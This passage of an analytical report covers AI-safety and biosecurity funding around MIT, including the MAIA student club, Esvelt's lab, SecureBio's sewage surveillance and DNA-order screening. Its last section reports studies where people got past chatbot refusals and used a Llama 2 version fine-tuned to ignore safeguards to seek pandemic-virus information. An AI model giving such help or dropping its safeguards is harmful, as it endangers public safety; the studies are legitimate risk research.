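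| Class | Approximate total | Fellows listed | Applicants | Fellows at MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,245,000 | 7 | more than 180 | Jon Gauthier |
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | more than 175 | Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | more than 380 | none |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 5 | 397 | Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | 11 | not given | none |

Four of the 41 fellows were at MIT. If each class split its money equally, they received about $960,000 in total, but the real sum could be quite different. The award ran only to the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, so a student who won it in the first year got far more than one who won it in the fourth. The total for 2021 is also uncertain, because Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives the number as four but profiles five fellows.

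A search for MIT in the funder's grants database finds none of this money, because the database lists "Open Phil AI Fellowship" as the recipient organisation for each class. Three other fellows had earlier degrees from MIT but held the award elsewhere. One of them, Cody Coleman, was at Stanford when he joined the class listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020).

The MIT fellows' subjects show how loose the terms were. Gauthier worked in brain and cognitive sciences, building computational models of how people learn and understand language, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). FLI would probably have asked how that work related to human extinction. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) describes Ilyas as interested in robust and reliable learning systems, the area in which the funder later backed Madry. Adebayo's interests included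 privacy and bias, and bias is close to FLI's example of work outside its scope. Tan worked on inferring people's goals and values from their behaviour while allowing for imperfect reasoning, which was the research nearest to alignment as Hadfield-Menell's group practises it.

Open Philanthropy also accepted fellows with links to AI companies. One 2018 fellow was a research scientist at DeepMind while he studied at Oxford, and a 2019 fellow was a student researcher at Google Brain.

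FLI's first call and Open Philanthropy's last one had the same doctoral deadline, October 29, 2021. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), the two funders split the funding equally for five of Open Philanthropy's eleven fellows, so adding the two programmes together would count those five twice. Open Philanthropy mistakenly calls them "Postdoctoral" Buterin fellows, but all five were doctoral students and appear on FLI's doctoral list. Casper isn't among them, so FLI presumably funded him on its own.

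Sharing the cost let each funder support more students for the same money. Because two donors with similar concerns backed the same people, the students had some protection if one donor withdrew, but the arrangement didn't bring many new people into the field.

### The pause in applications

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) decided not to accept applications for any of its three fellowships in the fall of 2026 and has given no timeline for reopening them. The announcement doesn't mention current fellows. FLI promised doctoral fellows five years of support, which would last until about 2031 for the class of 2026. Postdoctoral fellows seem more at risk of losing support, at least if FLI still renews their funding one year at a time.

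The pause doesn't appear to affect any current award at MIT, since Casper has graduated and a three-year fellowship from 2023 would have ended by about now. It matters more for the next MIT student who wants to work on existential safety with a professor who has no grant for it. That student can't turn to the Open Phil AI Fellowship, whose last listed class is from 2022. Some smaller programmes cover related subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes Prerna Ravi, an MIT student who studies how AI can help groups of people deliberate and reach agreement.

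## MIT AI Alignment: a student group with outside funding

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student club that began in 2022, is a place to start for MIT students who are curious about AI safety but have no fellowship or adviser in the field. *About MAIA* puts membership in the hundreds and lists Coefficient Giving as a funder. The club receives its grants through its "parent organization", the non-profit Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Max Tegmark, FLI's president, is the club's faculty adviser.

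### The first semester

MAIA grew out of a group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met weekly to read alignment papers. In autumn 2022 the group became two clubs, MAIA and the Harvard AI Safety Team (now the AI Safety Student Team), which ran many of their programmes together. More than 230 people applied to the introductory reading groups and about 130 enrolled. About 60 were still attending when the organisers published *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* late in the term.

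The organisers adapted a course by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Instead of setting homework, they had people eat and read during a two-hour meeting and then discuss the reading, which they thought improved both comprehension and discussion. The version in *AGISF adaptation for in person groups* has eight such meetings. However, the organisers misjudged the order of the material. Many participants liked recent research on the inner workings of neural networks best, but it came up only in weeks seven and eight, after many others had dropped out.

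The MIT groups lost significantly more people than the Harvard ones. The organisers suspected this was because the MIT groups started later, fewer friends joined together, and MIT students disliked reading groups. They also blamed the lack of an office. The Harvard club had one, where people worked and socialised between meetings, while MAIA moved from classroom to classroom.

Research got less attention than the organisers had planned. The clubs matched 20 students with mentors, but the scheme didn't start until late October and most of them didn't do much research. An MIT reading group on the science of deep learning had about eight regulars. It generated research ideas but attracted fewer newcomers than the organisers had hoped.

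### The club in 2026

MAIA still relies on an eight-week reading group to bring people in. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, sections of about ten meet weekly in the club's office with two facilitators. The club calls participants fellows and offers them discussion and a free dinner, but does not mention a stipend. The summer curriculum, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with machine learning and forecasts of AI progress, then covers how a system can end up with the wrong goal.

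Membership requires a separate application, which takes about an hour. Applicants need to have finished the reading group or have similar experience, and the executive board decides each case. Members can use the office at any hour and get free computing, research discussions and technical courses. People from elsewhere in the Boston area can join too. MAIA runs a weekend retreat with the Harvard club every semester. Between semesters, it holds bootcamps with CBAI that prepare students to reproduce published machine-learning papers.

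MIT AI Alignment reports more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its Slack community and 43 papers by members and alumni. The university's register of clubs listed 127 members in June 2026, but the gap may only mean that some active members hadn't registered. The papers are a weak measure of the club's work, since a student in a professor's laboratory might have written the same paper without joining the club.

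Members and alumni have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among others. MAIA doesn't say how many went to each. The club advertises jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, although FLI, its adviser's institute, has an employment pledge that discourages FLI fellows from joining either company.

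### Grants through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

Three of Open Philanthropy's grants to CBAI name MAIA. In February 2023, it recommended $143,751 to rent the office space that the organisers had lacked the previous autumn. The $612,470 grant followed in December 2023. In October 2024, the two student clubs together received $1,170,000 for running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Student AI Safety Groups*. If they split it equally, MAIA has received about $1.34 million from the three grants, close to Madry's $1.43 million for robustness research.

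Other grants helped the club less directly. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* describes a grant for outreach and teaching that included both clubs. With the entries from Good Ventures and Longterm Wiki added, grants to CBAI total about $3.7 million.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, and a research programme for Harvard and MIT students |
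| February 2023 | $143,751 | Office space for MAIA |
| March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and teaching, including both student clubs |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's running costs and office space |
| Probably December 2023 | $550,000 | Teaching and outreach for Harvard students |
| After December 2023 | $78,000 | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of both clubs |
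| May 2025 | $350,000 | Summer research fellowship for up to 15 people |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference run by members of the Harvard club |

Neither 2025 grant was for MAIA's running costs. The club still names Coefficient Giving as a funder in 2026, so either the 2024 money has lasted or these lists are missing a renewal.

These sums are unusually large for a student club, even in this field. MAIA's first office grant alone was about 19 times the annual budget of one American AI safety group that Open Philanthropy considered typical. That budget was about $7,500 and covered food, books, digital services and a retreat.

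Open Philanthropy probably directed most of the money CBAI received from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023 and 2024, as well as the grants made through its own affiliates. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on tax filings, lists $3.5 million from three grantmakers in those years: $2.4 million from the community foundation, $976,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and $152,000 from Good Ventures. Community foundations often pass on money for donors who hold accounts with them, and Open Philanthropy's published recommendations to CBAI for the same two years total more than $3 million. MIT AI Alignment also takes donations from the public, but doesn't publish the amounts.

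### A budget for recruiting people

Open Philanthropy funded FutureTech and Madry from its budget for risks from advanced AI. It funded MAIA from a budget for "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophic risks, which it later called capacity building. Unlike a research grant, a community grant is supposed to bring capable people into the field, so MAIA could be worth the money to its funder even if it published nothing.

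Asya, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. She starts from the argument that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on important work nearly doubles your lifetime impact. She acknowledges that this depends on how easily people can be persuaded and on how good your own work would have been.

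The team has survey evidence that careers can be influenced. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter of them (82) named a university group, more than named any other influence. They answered without a list of options, which makes the result more credible. But the survey left out group members who lost interest, and some of the 82 would have found the field anyway.

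80,000 Hours, a careers charity that supports this kind of work, warns in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that university groups can easily fall apart without strong organisers. Student clubs regularly lose their organisers to graduation. MAIA has survived four years of this turnover, probably helped by a permanent office and a parent organisation, which remain when students graduate.

### The charge of a closed culture

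Critics object to the recruitment itself. They worry that when one funder funds the club, the office, the retreat and sometimes the eventual employer, a student can go from curiosity about AI safety to a career in it without meeting anyone whose job is to disagree. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses, including MIT. Open Philanthropy was paying many of the student leaders through a fellowship.

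Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the wider community that such a student joins in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research sustain each other, and that members carry the same ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which calls the study an ethnography, infers from it a risk of monoculture, because the community relies heavily on close networks, shared jargon and reputation.

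Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and takes a job building language models. Some of MAIA's alumni may well have followed that path. But student clubs are not among the four activities the study examines, so it is poor evidence about how MAIA affects anyone's opinions. The study is also an ethnography, which can show how members of a community might come to think alike, but a survey would be needed to measure how much they do.

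Ahmed was fairly sympathetic to the people involved. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, she said that most of those she had interviewed were very earnest and that not all of them identified as effective altruists. Many seemed to want a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma. But she complained that the field's leading figures never have to discuss what money and careers would be lost if they were wrong.

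There is also some evidence that the field is not uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But 17 people can't represent a field, and all of them had already chosen to work on AI safety, so they may disagree about how a disaster would happen while still assuming that one is likely enough to justify devoting a career to it.

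Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes the trade-off more evenly, saying that researchers who built their own institutions outside academia left behind some of its problems and perhaps some of its strengths. MAIA is less exposed to this than a cluster of safety non-profits would be, because most of its student members presumably also take classes from professors who don't share their worries.

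### What participants believe

The clubs select for people who already take the risk seriously, though some programmes do so more than others. The Harvard club first admitted people by a rough test of whether they were "considering career in alignment", according to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*. The organisers liked the result because everyone took the subject seriously. MAIA's reading group requires only curiosity and a willingness to engage with hard questions. But MAIA's registered mission includes fostering a community of people who "share the same concerns", and in 2022 the organisers asked well-connected students to recruit their friends.

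The organisers would reply that they recruited mainly by appealing to intellectual interest. They presented alignment as a fascinating technical problem first and a moral cause second, so that nobody had to accept effective altruism to join. They also held a debate on whether research on learning from human feedback does more good than harm. People in AI safety disagree on that question, although both sides can agree that advanced AI is dangerous.

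Some people who run such programmes share part of the critics' worry. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments but leave believing the conclusions. This is bad for research because someone who misunderstands a danger is likely to work on the wrong solution. The post also considers the opposite view, that people may do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters.

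The organisers' evidence about whether the group changed people's minds comes mostly from two retreats in 2022, which 85 people attended, including guests. At each retreat, "multiple participants" said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The organisers did not say how many, and career plans made at the end of an exciting weekend may not last. The organisers could have learned more from the roughly 70 people who enrolled in the reading groups and then stopped coming. Some may have found the arguments weak, while others were probably just busy with coursework.

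Adam, a student in one of Asya's case studies, shows how selection and persuasion can both be at work. He had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At college he joined the Harvard club's reading group, where he made most of his close friends, who shared his worry. He became increasingly convinced that the problem was urgent, then took time off from his studies to work at Redwood Research, whose staff the club had introduced him to through a retreat. His growing sense of urgency could have come from his friends or from the rapid improvement in language models at the time.

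The organisers could separate these effects better than an outside critic can. In 2022 they sometimes gave different sections different readings to see which worked better. They could assign a good sceptical paper to only some sections, and ask everyone in the first and last weeks how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. MAIA's current list of course topics includes threat models, evidence for misalignment and careers in AI safety, but no separate session on the case against worrying.

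## Kevin Esvelt's group and the biosecurity organisations around it

Open Philanthropy funded MAIA to bring new people into AI safety, but its biosecurity money at MIT went mostly to one established laboratory, the Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab. The group's director, the biochemist Kevin Esvelt, became known for a way of altering wild species and later turned to preventing engineered pandemics. He also co-founded two non-profits, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation, according to GESDA's *Kevin Esvelt*. Much of the biosecurity work now takes place at these non-profits.

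### From gene drives to pandemics

A gene normally has an even chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all the offspring inherit it, which lets a genetic change spread from a few animals through a whole wild population. Aspen Ideas' *Kevin Esvelt* credits Esvelt as the first to see, in 2013, that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could produce such drives. Before testing the idea, he and his colleagues described it publicly and pointed out the need for safeguards, according to GCSP's *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt*.

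The group's interest in pandemics follows fairly directly from its work on gene drives. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) observed that before CRISPR drives, nobody had imagined that one person could edit a wild species. Biologists might therefore stumble on other ways to engineer something that spreads exponentially. A harmful gene drive spreads slowly, and a second drive can overwrite it, but a virus can spread much faster, and defenders have nothing as dependable to release against it.

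In March 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,000,000 over two years for Esvelt's research on global catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. In March 2021, it recommended the same amount over another two years, for biosecurity alone. In December 2022, it recommended $2,648,881 over three years for biosecurity research "primarily focused on early detection". By then the stated purpose had narrowed, while the yearly amount had risen from $500,000 to about $883,000. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy added a gift of $264,000, described more broadly as support for the group's "research and related activities". The four direct grants total about $4.9 million.

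Gene drives could plausibly have served the two purposes that disappeared, for instance by altering the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The money probably sped up a move that Esvelt had already begun, and the narrowing doesn't show that the funder pushed him out of his old subject. SecureDNA traces its screening project to 2019, when his first grant still covered three fields, and he had called for safeguards on his own invention years earlier. Part of the change may also be administrative, since a different member of staff investigated the second grant and Open Philanthropy filed it under biosecurity instead of global catastrophic risks in general.

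### Grants outside the Media Lab

Other grants supported the group without passing through the Media Lab. Open Philanthropy recommended $451,571 over two years to BERI, the charity that also helps Hadfield-Menell's group, for its collaboration with Sculpting Evolution, and later added $100,000. The total is about 18 times the $30,000 grant for Hadfield-Menell's group, enough to pay for staff as well as small purchases.

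The largest single grant, $5,318,000 over three years, went to the Centre for Effective Altruism for a shared office in Boston. Open Philanthropy intended the office for biosecurity teams, including Esvelt's laboratory and its collaborators. The grant exceeds the four direct grants combined, but only part of it counts as support for Esvelt because other teams share the space.

An $85,000 grant in November 2021 helped the journalist Michael Specter teach a course with Esvelt and develop a seminar for fellows of MIT's Knight Science Journalism programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Michael Specter — Course Development Support*. This is the course grant on the funder's list of awards to MIT. Like MAIA's funding, it came from the capacity-building budget.

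SecureBio has received about $9.5 million from the same funder. Its first grant, probably in November 2022, was $1,420,937 over three years, which Open Philanthropy described as support for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. The next was $570,000 for an early-warning project under Jeff Kaufman. Open Philanthropy revised that amount in October 2024, so the $340,000 reported elsewhere for Kaufman's project is probably the original figure for the same grant. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records $4,000,000 over three years for SecureBio to spend as it sees fit. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) lists another $3,430,000 for SecureBio's detection programme, granted in February 2025. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) and *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) list two small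 grants from the following month, totalling $55,550, for work on tests of AI models' biological knowledge.

Counting the whole Boston office, about $15.3 million went to organisations around the group, roughly three times what the Media Lab received directly.

### Growth as the warning sign

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), which began in Esvelt's group in 2021, sequences whatever genetic material is in a sample of sewage, a method called metagenomic sequencing. This can detect a virus that nobody has seen before, which a standard test can't do because it looks for a known piece of a virus's genetic sequence. Much of what the NAO finds is new to science and nearly all of it is harmless, so an unfamiliar sequence alone is not a reason for alarm.

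The Consortium proposed looking for sequences that grow exponentially. Suppose a laboratory reads the same number of fragments from a city's sewage every week and counts those that come from three sources:

| Source | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut bacterium | 50,000 | 46,000 | 53,000 | 48,000 | 52,000 | 49,000 |
| One-off contamination | 0 | 0 | 900 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
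| New virus | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |

In week 6 there are still less than 1 percent as many fragments from the virus as from the bacterium, whose count swings by thousands from week to week. A search for common sequences would miss the virus, and a search for sudden jumps would find the contamination first. The virus stands out because its count doubles steadily. An infection that passes from person to person multiplies by a roughly constant factor while there are plenty of people left to infect. If infections also double every week, only one-sixteenth as many people will have caught the virus when an alarm is raised in week 6 as when one is raised in week 10.

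With millions of different sequences in the sewage, many will double by chance in any given week, for example from 10 fragments to 20. The Consortium's method therefore cuts each sequence into overlapping strings of about 30 to 40 letters, called k-mers. All the k-mers from one virus should rise together, and thousands of them are very unlikely to do that by chance for several weeks running. A computer can then assemble the k-mers into a longer sequence, which a biologist can use to work out what is growing.

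Heavy rain can dilute a sample and make everything in it look rarer. For known viruses, the Consortium suggested correcting for such effects by comparing each count with that of a stable, common organism, such as a harmless plant virus that people excrete after eating peppers.

Exponential growth alone doesn't distinguish a dangerous virus from an ordinary winter cold, which also spreads exponentially for a while. The growth is also detectable only once enough infected people live upstream. The Consortium wrote that an observatory could "reliably detect any and all" such threats within days or weeks of their introduction, a very confident claim for a proposal that rested on other laboratories' experiments.

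### Results from sewage and nasal swabs

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) works with university laboratories and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in a network called CASPER. By October 30, 2025, the network was processing sewage from twenty American cities and typically reading about a billion pairs of fragments per sample, according to the NAO's *CASPER*.

SecureBio (2026) reported that the network had published 1.3 trillion reads by March 2026, more than half of all the metagenomic wastewater data in the main public archive. Its partners had detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people, but SecureBio acknowledges that it doesn't know how many other cases the network missed. The sequences are detailed enough to distinguish strains. One mumps detection matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it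 probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller.

SecureBio has also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston. Swabs cover far fewer people than sewage, but sequencing them can recover almost the whole genome of some viruses. In a separate study with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the company Ginkgo, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft toilet waste than in city sewage. SecureBio calls this result preliminary.

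Most of these finds are viruses that scientists already knew about, so they are only indirect evidence that the system would catch a new one. The network also searches for signs of genetic engineering, such as a fragment that joins two sequences not normally found together. This search found an engineered virus, which proved harmless and came from vaccine development at one of the sites. That find is a better test because the software had to detect an unusual sequence rather than match one on a list.

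The CASPER description lists alerts for known pathogens and the search for signs of engineering as the two ways the NAO uses the data. It does not mention the growth search that was central to the 2021 proposal. SecureBio has also worked on growth detection, starting with viruses already in reference databases. Detecting growth without a database is harder, but it would matter most for a natural virus that nobody has seen, because such a virus would not be on any list of known pathogens or show signs of engineering.

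Speed is another weakness. SecureBio says it usually takes fourteen days to get from taking a sample to a usable result, and it wants to cut that to three. As of March 2026, the network's best time was seven days. Detecting an outbreak eleven days sooner would mean about a third as many people were infected at detection if infections double weekly, or about a thirteenth as many if they double every three days.

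### Screening DNA orders in secret

SecureDNA works on an earlier step, preventing people from obtaining dangerous DNA. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies, and the members of one industry association voluntarily screen an estimated 80 percent of the world's supply. Screening compares orders with a list of hazards, but an order may contain a customer's trade secret, and someone malicious could use the list to choose which viruses to try. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe a way to compare the two while keeping both private in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*.

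The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and uses a one-way function, called a hash, to turn each piece into a code. The same piece always produces the same code, but nobody can reverse the function to recover the piece. The codes can then be compared with a database of codes for hazardous pieces without revealing any DNA sequences.

This isn't secure enough by itself, because an attacker could hash every published genome and compare the results with the stolen codes. Baum and colleagues therefore mix a secret key into each code and give the key to a separate computer, the keyserver. The keyserver has to apply the key without learning what the piece is, which needs only a small trick.

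Suppose a piece of DNA corresponds to the number 6 and the secret key is 5. The company picks a random number, 7, and sends the keyserver 6 × 7, or 42. The keyserver multiplies this by its key and returns 210. The company divides by 7 and gets 30, the keyed code it wanted (6 × 5). The keyserver receives only 42, which could have come from many starting numbers. In this toy version the company could discover the key by dividing 30 by 6, so the real system uses mathematical operations much harder to reverse.

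The keyserver also limits how many codes anyone can request, which stops a dishonest company from testing endless guesses against the database. To protect the key, the designers split it among several servers. If there are five servers and any three are enough for screening, for instance, a thief who breaks into two learns nothing about the key, and screening continues if two fail. The servers regularly replace their shares of the key, so a thief can't collect enough of them by breaking into one server at a time over several months.

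Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from anonymised orders to companies in the United States, Europe and China. More than 99 percent of the sequences passed. The system would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes, and each of those genes was closely related to the hazard it matched. The system flagged none of the orders for DNA used to store data, which have nothing to do with biology.

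The researchers therefore counted no false alarms. Some customers might disagree, because a laboratory studying a milder relative of a dangerous virus would still be refused unless it had an exemption certificate, which the system can issue to authorised researchers. The trial is good evidence that screening would seldom interrupt honest customers. Presumably none of the orders came from a determined attacker, so the trial provides little evidence that the system would stop one. Baum and colleagues leave the method for recognising hazards to a companion paper.

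Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle to screening. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run, and its designers estimate that $50,000 of hardware would be enough to screen all the world's DNA synthesis for five years. Companies in the United States don't yet have to use such a system. In *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* (October 2026), Coller supported a Senate bill that would require screening, but warned that the safeguard "would have to fail only once". He also wants the government to pay for much faster production of vaccines and drugs.

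Six of the paper's 30 authors listed an MIT affiliation, including Esvelt and the CSAIL cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Twelve, again including Esvelt, belonged to the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland. MIT contributed ideas and people, but the foundation owns the working system and runs its servers.

### The dispute about publishing hazardous findings

The secret list reflects Esvelt's broader view that scientists should not publish some findings. Many research programmes look for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic and share the viruses' genomes so that others can prepare. Esvelt and his co-authors on the screening paper call these programmes well-intentioned but argue that the published genomes give more and more people the means to start a pandemic as DNA gets cheaper and more people learn to assemble viruses. SecureBio also wants to restrict the spread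 of dangerous genomes.

One objection is that defenders need this information too. Coller, who isn't writing about Esvelt, recalls that in 2020 scientists designed a candidate vaccine within days of the coronavirus genome's publication. If they had known of the virus years earlier, they might have started even sooner.

The screening paper responds to this indirectly. It notes that the world has shown it can't stop a pandemic from killing millions, and it favours not making a future threat credible by putting it on a public list. On this view, early warning about a virus that has never infected anyone gives an attacker a target but gives defenders little they can use. The 2020 genome was different because the virus was already spreading, and keeping its sequence secret would have protected nobody.

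Much depends on how good the defences are. The Group of 7 has endorsed a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. If governments could reliably meet that goal, or could make and stockpile vaccines for viruses that haven't yet spread, advance knowledge would help defenders more, which would weaken the case for secrecy. Neither side can easily prove its point, because nobody can count the attacks secrecy has prevented or the vaccines it has delayed.

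Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Under the SecureDNA design, nobody holds a readable copy of the full hazard list, and a scientist can add an entry without the other contributors learning what it is. A wrong entry could block legitimate research, and the customer would have trouble disputing it because the system shows a match only when the hazard is already public. The trial produced no false alarms, but this offers limited reassurance because it used hazards from export-control lists and the scientific literature, not entries added in secret.

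Someone else may discover and publish a withheld finding, in which case secrecy only delays the danger. SecureBio at least partly accepts this, since it describes restriction as a way to gain time to build defences. A delay of a few years could still help a lot if governments used it to install better detection and protective equipment, but would otherwise help very little.

Early in his career, Esvelt described gene drives openly before testing them, and Aspen Ideas still calls him an advocate of open science. The Consortium's comparison of gene drives and viruses suggests that this openness is consistent with the secrecy he favours for some other findings, because publishing is safer when the defence is quick and reliable, as it is for a gene drive that a second drive can overwrite. SecureBio also publishes much of its own sequencing data, so the secrecy that it and Esvelt favour is limited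 to findings they consider especially dangerous.

### Why the work moved out of the university

The NAO became a joint project with SecureBio in 2022 and finished leaving MIT in November 2024. It changed its name to SecureBio Detection in March 2026. SecureBio said the reason was that many new contacts kept asking how the two organisations were related.

A university laboratory is poorly suited to running a pilot warning system. Somebody has to collect samples every week, keep the software running and call a health department when measles appears, and a doctoral student can't build a thesis on doing this reliably for years. SecureBio can hire permanent engineers and technicians to do it. It can process more than 80 samples a week, and in April 2026 it was due to move into 7,500 square feet of laboratory space in Kendall Square, next to the MIT campus.

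Overhead may have been another reason, because MIT doesn't have to cover any on a grant to SecureBio. If the $2,648,881 grant of December 2022 included the funder's usual 10 percent for overhead, about $2.4 million remained for direct costs. At its present overhead rate, MIT could have had to cover up to $1.25 million more itself.

SecureDNA had a different reason to become independent. It wants DNA companies in China, Europe and the United States to trust one screening service, and it presents itself as politically neutral. A Swiss foundation can make that claim more easily than a laboratory at an American university that does a lot of defence research.

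After the detection work moved out, it still depended on Open Philanthropy, which the NAO described as its primary funder in late 2025. CASPER as a whole had broader support, with Inkfish funding two of the partner laboratories and the National Science Foundation supporting a third. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio Detection $17.2 million for about a year's work, nearly twice the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants to SecureBio since SecureBio was founded.

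The new grant makes SecureBio less dependent on one couple's money, but it creates a conflict of interest, because another team at SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risk. SecureBio says the money can pay only for detection, the two teams have separate leaders and budgets, and the grant doesn't limit what anyone there may publish. These terms are sensible but can't entirely remove the problem, since SecureBio's leaders now have a large programme to keep running and may hope the foundation will renew its support. SecureBio AI has other work to fall back on, including a contract to develop tests for the European Commission, which SecureBio announced in February 2026.

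### The group at MIT in 2026

Esvelt still directs Sculpting Evolution, and MIT granted him tenure from July 1, 2026, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure* (2026). His position is now permanent, unlike those of research staff paid from grants and gifts or of Casper, who has left for Harvard, but tenure doesn't fund a laboratory. The three-year grant from December 2022 should have run out around the end of 2025, and the $264,000 gift would not support more than a few people for long.

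The group also has funding and research interests outside the effective altruism movement. Esvelt won an early-career award from the National Science Foundation in 2020. The Media Lab's announcement of his tenure gives most prominence to Mice Against Ticks, a project to engineer mice on Nantucket that are immune to Lyme disease, with residents deciding whether to go ahead. The group has also developed "daisy drives", a type of gene drive that fades out, so that a community can alter its local wildlife without affecting wildlife elsewhere.

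Esvelt still works on biosecurity at MIT. He has written in *Science* about mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, and has studied the dangerous biological information that AI chatbots can provide. But the NAO's staff and laboratory are now at SecureBio, and the SecureDNA Foundation runs the screening service. The ecological engineering work, which Open Philanthropy did not mention in its later grants, has stayed at MIT.

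## Studies of whether AI helps people cause biological harm

Esvelt and others at MIT also began a line of research on whether AI chatbots could help someone with little training start a pandemic. Their first two studies, both from 2023, were small and had no group working without a chatbot, but advocates of tighter AI rules soon cited the first as evidence. Larger controlled studies appeared in 2026, and none of their authors lists MIT as an affiliation.

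### A classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes one hour of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Michael Specter is one of the paper's five authors, so this was probably the course that Open Philanthropy's $85,000 grant helped him teach with Esvelt.

Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. Their task was to find out whether chatbots would help someone like them cause a pandemic. Each group used chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard, on one shared computer and could use search engines on personal devices.

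Within an hour, the chatbots had named four viruses, outlined how laboratories produce viruses from synthetic DNA, and suggested where someone without the skills might get help. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got around the refusals and the third encountered none.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified". The condition matters because they thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic. They acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a novice through the whole process, but attributed this more to gaps in public knowledge about dangerous viruses than to the chatbots' weaknesses. This explanation fits Esvelt's view that scientists should keep some findings secret.

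They mainly recommended that outside experts test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data (which they estimated at under 1 percent of the papers in PubMed, the main medical index), and that all DNA suppliers screen their orders. SecureBio now does this kind of testing, and SecureDNA does this kind of screening. The paper lists Esvelt's positions at both.

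Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence was thin, calling the study a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous set of experiments. They relied on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The authors came from the Media Lab, SecureBio, the SecureDNA Foundation, MIT's Sloan School and Harvard's Graduate School of Design. The acknowledgements list no funder, though Open Philanthropy was supporting both Esvelt's laboratory and SecureBio at the time.

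### Models with published weights

The second study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), examined what happens to a model's safeguards once anyone can download the model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people around Boston, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted a historical pandemic virus. The researchers chose a virus they considered unlikely to spread widely today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

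Participants spent one to three hours asking openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards. Other developers had trained the "Spicy" version to ignore those safeguards, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers. Participants could also search the web.

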